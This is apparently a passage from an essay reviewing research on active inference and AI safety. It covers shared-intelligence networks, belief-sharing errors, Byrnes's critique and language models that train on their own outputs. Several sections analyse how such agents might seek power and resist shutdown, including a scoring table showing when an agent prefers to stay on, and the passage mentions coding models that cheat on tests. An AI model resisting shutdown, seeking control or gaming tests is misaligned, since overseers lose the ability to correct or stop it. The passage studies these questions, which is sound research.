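The third claimed advantage concerns groups of agents. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) set out a research program at VERSES for networks in which people and machines exchange beliefs. They expect advanced AI to emerge from such networks and call the result "shared intelligence".

They illustrate the idea with an elephant in a dark room. One person could identify it by feeling the tail, the legs and the trunk in turn. Six people could do it faster by telling one another what they feel, if they all have the concepts "tail", "leg" and "trunk". Artificial agents would likewise need some parts of their generative models in common. Their messages would contain probabilities and a measure of confidence, and would identify the sender and the relevant part of the shared model.

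Friston and colleagues argue that explicit models would be easier to audit for bias and would help machines take a person's perspective. They also write that shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which shared generative models provide. Whether shared models produce shared goals depends on which parts the agents share. Two robots could agree about the location of the only charger and still compete for it. Even identical preference tables wouldn't prevent the conflict, because "my battery is full" refers to a different battery in each robot. To cooperate, the robots need to prefer a common outcome, such as both batteries being charged. Reward learners can also have a common reward and exchange models and messages.

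Sharing beliefs can also spread mistakes. Suppose an agent assigns a 50 percent probability to a road being closed, then receives a report that is four times as likely if the road is closed as if it is open. The probability should rise to 80 percent. If five neighbors repeat the same report and the agent counts them as five independent reports, the probability rises to 99.9 percent. Labeling each message with its immediate sender wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs the original source of the information.

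Friston and colleagues acknowledge some of the dangers, including echo chambers, networks that settle into relationships like those of predators and prey, and abuses of power. They also say that technical measures alone can't resolve the problem of bias. In the January 2024 revision of their paper, they describe the theory of shared intelligence as established but rate even a proof of principle as "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years.

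They also describe Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a precise preference for reward and only vague preferences about everything else. If they are right, some active inference agents are reward learners, so using active inference can't by itself make an agent safer.

### Why such agents might seek control

Some people who take active inference seriously draw the opposite conclusion about its safety. They connect it with instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favor the same means. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes the general argument with an agent that only calculates digits of π, which would still have reason to acquire resources and remove threats. It also cites a proof that certain symmetries in an environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power. For active inference, the argument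 runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy over its planning horizon.
2. The theory doesn't fix the horizon, and a software agent could plan for an indefinite future.
3. Knowledge improves the agent's forecasts, and control lets it bring about the outcomes it prefers.
4. The agent can neither learn nor act after someone switches it off.
5. It will therefore seek knowledge, control and self-preservation, whatever its particular preferences.

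On this view, minimizing expected free energy amounts to instrumental convergence.

The planning horizon matters because acquiring control usually makes a plan's score worse at first. Suppose that installing a backup power supply adds 2 to the score, where lower is better, and then subtracts 0.1 at every later step. An agent that plans six steps ahead, like EcoNet, won't install it, but one that plans 1,000 steps ahead can improve its score by about 100 by doing so. The agent gets this improvement only if it expects power failures to keep it from its preferred outcomes. As with the power grid, the backup supply would make its score worse if its preference prior allowed for the normal number of failures.

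The drive for knowledge comes from the information term, so it depends less on the preferences. A strong enough preference can still outweigh it, as with the delusion box.

Wilson and colleagues show how preferences determine whether an agent keeps the control it gains. They measure control by empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. Their agent is in a T-shaped maze where one arm, chosen at random, has cheese and the other has an electric shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters either arm, it can't leave.

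At first, the agent predicts the same result for left and right, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After it visits the cue, it predicts a different result for each of the three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. It then goes to the cheese, where it is trapped and has zero empowerment. An agent that prefers to see the same thing repeatedly would go straight into a trap. The first agent increases its control on the way to its goal and then gives that control up, which supports the instrumental argument but not the idea that such agents seek control for its own sake.

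Wilson and colleagues also propose that as an agent's empowerment rises, people should govern it less by external constraints and more by shaping its preferences. The maze doesn't support this advice, because a single agent passes through their intermediate, high and zero levels of agency in two moves, and a locked door would have stopped it at each level.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) discusses an earlier result that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky. Ordinary preferences make policies differ in risk, so this result doesn't show that an agent with a definite goal will maximize control. Kiefer locates the agent's "survival instinct" in its preference distribution, which penalizes departures from the conditions the agent needs.

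Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) go further in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They argue that planning by AIXI, an idealized reward maximizer that considers every computable environment, is equivalent to minimizing expected free energy. They also argue that AIXI would seek power to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, even when this brings no immediate advantage in reward. They prove that as a learning agent's policy approaches AIXI's, an approximate measure of the agent's empowerment rises to the true value. The measure becomes more accurate, but this doesn't show that the agent moves to situations where its true empowerment is higher.

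Self-preservation depends most directly on how the designer represents being switched off. Suppose "off" is one of two outcomes the agent can forecast, and it plans 100 steps ahead. Leaving information aside, its scores are:

| Preferred probability of being off | Keep running | Shut down now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 691 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 691 | 0.1 |

The first agent would try hard to stay on, and the third would try to switch itself off. The second is indifferent until we add the information term, which favors staying on because an agent learns nothing while it is off. If it also prefers a warm room that only it can heat, it has another reason to resist shutdown. A designer could instead stop counting the score at shutdown. Since risk and ambiguity are never negative, an agent with little left to learn could then improve its score by shutting down early. Reward learners'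 behavior also depends on how their designers score the time after a shutdown.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which an active inference agent with a limited supply of energy settled into a stable pattern that conserved energy and gave it reliable observations. An agent built to keep its future actions and states varied continued to explore. This shows that active inference can produce self-preserving behavior in a small world, but not that every preference prior would.

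Wen also expects instrumental convergence in the language-mediated design, including bargaining over resources, and recommends watching for survival strategies among obsolete agents facing replacement. Wen's safeguard is to require agents to state such intermediate goals in plain language and to keep records that people can audit. This helps only if the stated goals are the ones driving the agents' behavior.

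### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the free energy principle helps anyone understand or build an agent. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its supporters often agree. A tautology can still be useful, as theorems are, so he asks whether this one makes any particular problem easier to solve.

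Byrnes uses a thermostat as his test case. He asks what happens if its spring sticks, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater. Someone who thinks in terms of feedback can answer quickly. For example, if the heater runs only when both thermostats signal for heat, the room stays near the lower of the two settings. Byrnes argues that describing the thermostats as "predicting" a constant temperature makes such questions harder to answer. He says the same of a lizard that learns to find warm places when it is cold, which he would describe as a reinforcement learner with a reward based on temperature.

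Byrnes also objects to using the word "prediction" for both what a thermostat does and what a weather computer does, since only the computer builds a model of what will happen. He argues that learning to predict differs from learning to act, because an agent that predicts wrongly can then see what the right prediction would have been, while one that acts badly doesn't see which action would have been better.

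These objections are strongest against using the principle as evidence of safety, since it describes bacteria and thermostats as readily as people. They are weaker against the planning agents, which make explicit forecasts and use them to compare actions they have never tried. Byrnes's final objection, that people can want something without expecting it, doesn't apply to agents with a separate preference table. He doesn't object to the narrower hypothesis that the cortex interprets the senses by something like Bayesian inference.

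Roman Leventov argued in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that none of Byrnes's criticisms is both valid and strong. But he considers active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it can't yet handle how inference and decisions depend on context. He expects it to remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has.

### Predictors whose outputs become their data

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models could come to resemble active inference agents without anyone designing them that way. During pretraining, a model can only change its predictions to fit the text. After deployment, people publish its outputs and act on its advice, and some of the results end up in the text that trains its successors. The model's outputs then work like actions, and the later training data like observations of their effects.

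The researchers describe three ways for developers to close this loop, from loosest to tightest: training the next model on published outputs that nobody has filtered out, fine-tuning it on users' conversations, or having the model learn continuously from what users say. They predict that a tighter loop would make models better at recognizing themselves, much as a person watching dozens of security cameras could find their own image by waving.

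In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) give the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from the model, and it spreads to papers and blogs. Training the next model on those pages reinforces the same internal computation. Over many rounds, training could favor computations that make the world's text more like the model's predictions. Kulveit and Hadshar call these consequences speculative and stress that the process doesn't require the model to want anything.

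For this to happen, the model's outputs must make up or influence enough of the later training data, and successive models must be similar enough for the same computations to recur. The outputs must also make the text easier to predict, which feedback alone doesn't ensure. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 20 percent of explanations and a chatbot uses it in 60 percent. If half of the explanations in the next model's training data come from the chatbot, the phrase will appear in 40 percent of them. The text has moved toward the chatbot's habits, but the average surprise of finding the phrase present or absent has risen from 0.50 to 0.67. If the chatbot used the phrase only 2 percent of the time, the average surprise would fall to 0.35. It would stay at 0.50 if the chatbot used the phrase exactly as often as people do.

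Pretraining also provides no direct incentive to influence future text, because one training run does not reinforce a computation for making the next run's text more predictable. The computation can persist into the next model only if its outputs lead that model to learn it again. This selection could favor whatever people like to copy, including surprising text.

The recent coding models that cheat on tests do learn from the results of their actions, but they learn through a reward, so their behavior is little evidence of what prediction alone would produce. Researchers could run a better test by training two series of models purely on prediction, including each model's outputs in its successor's data in one series and filtering them out in the other. They could then give both series the same opportunities to influence later text. If the series trained on its predecessors' outputs increasingly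 made that text easier to predict, by more than copying their phrases could explain, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument.
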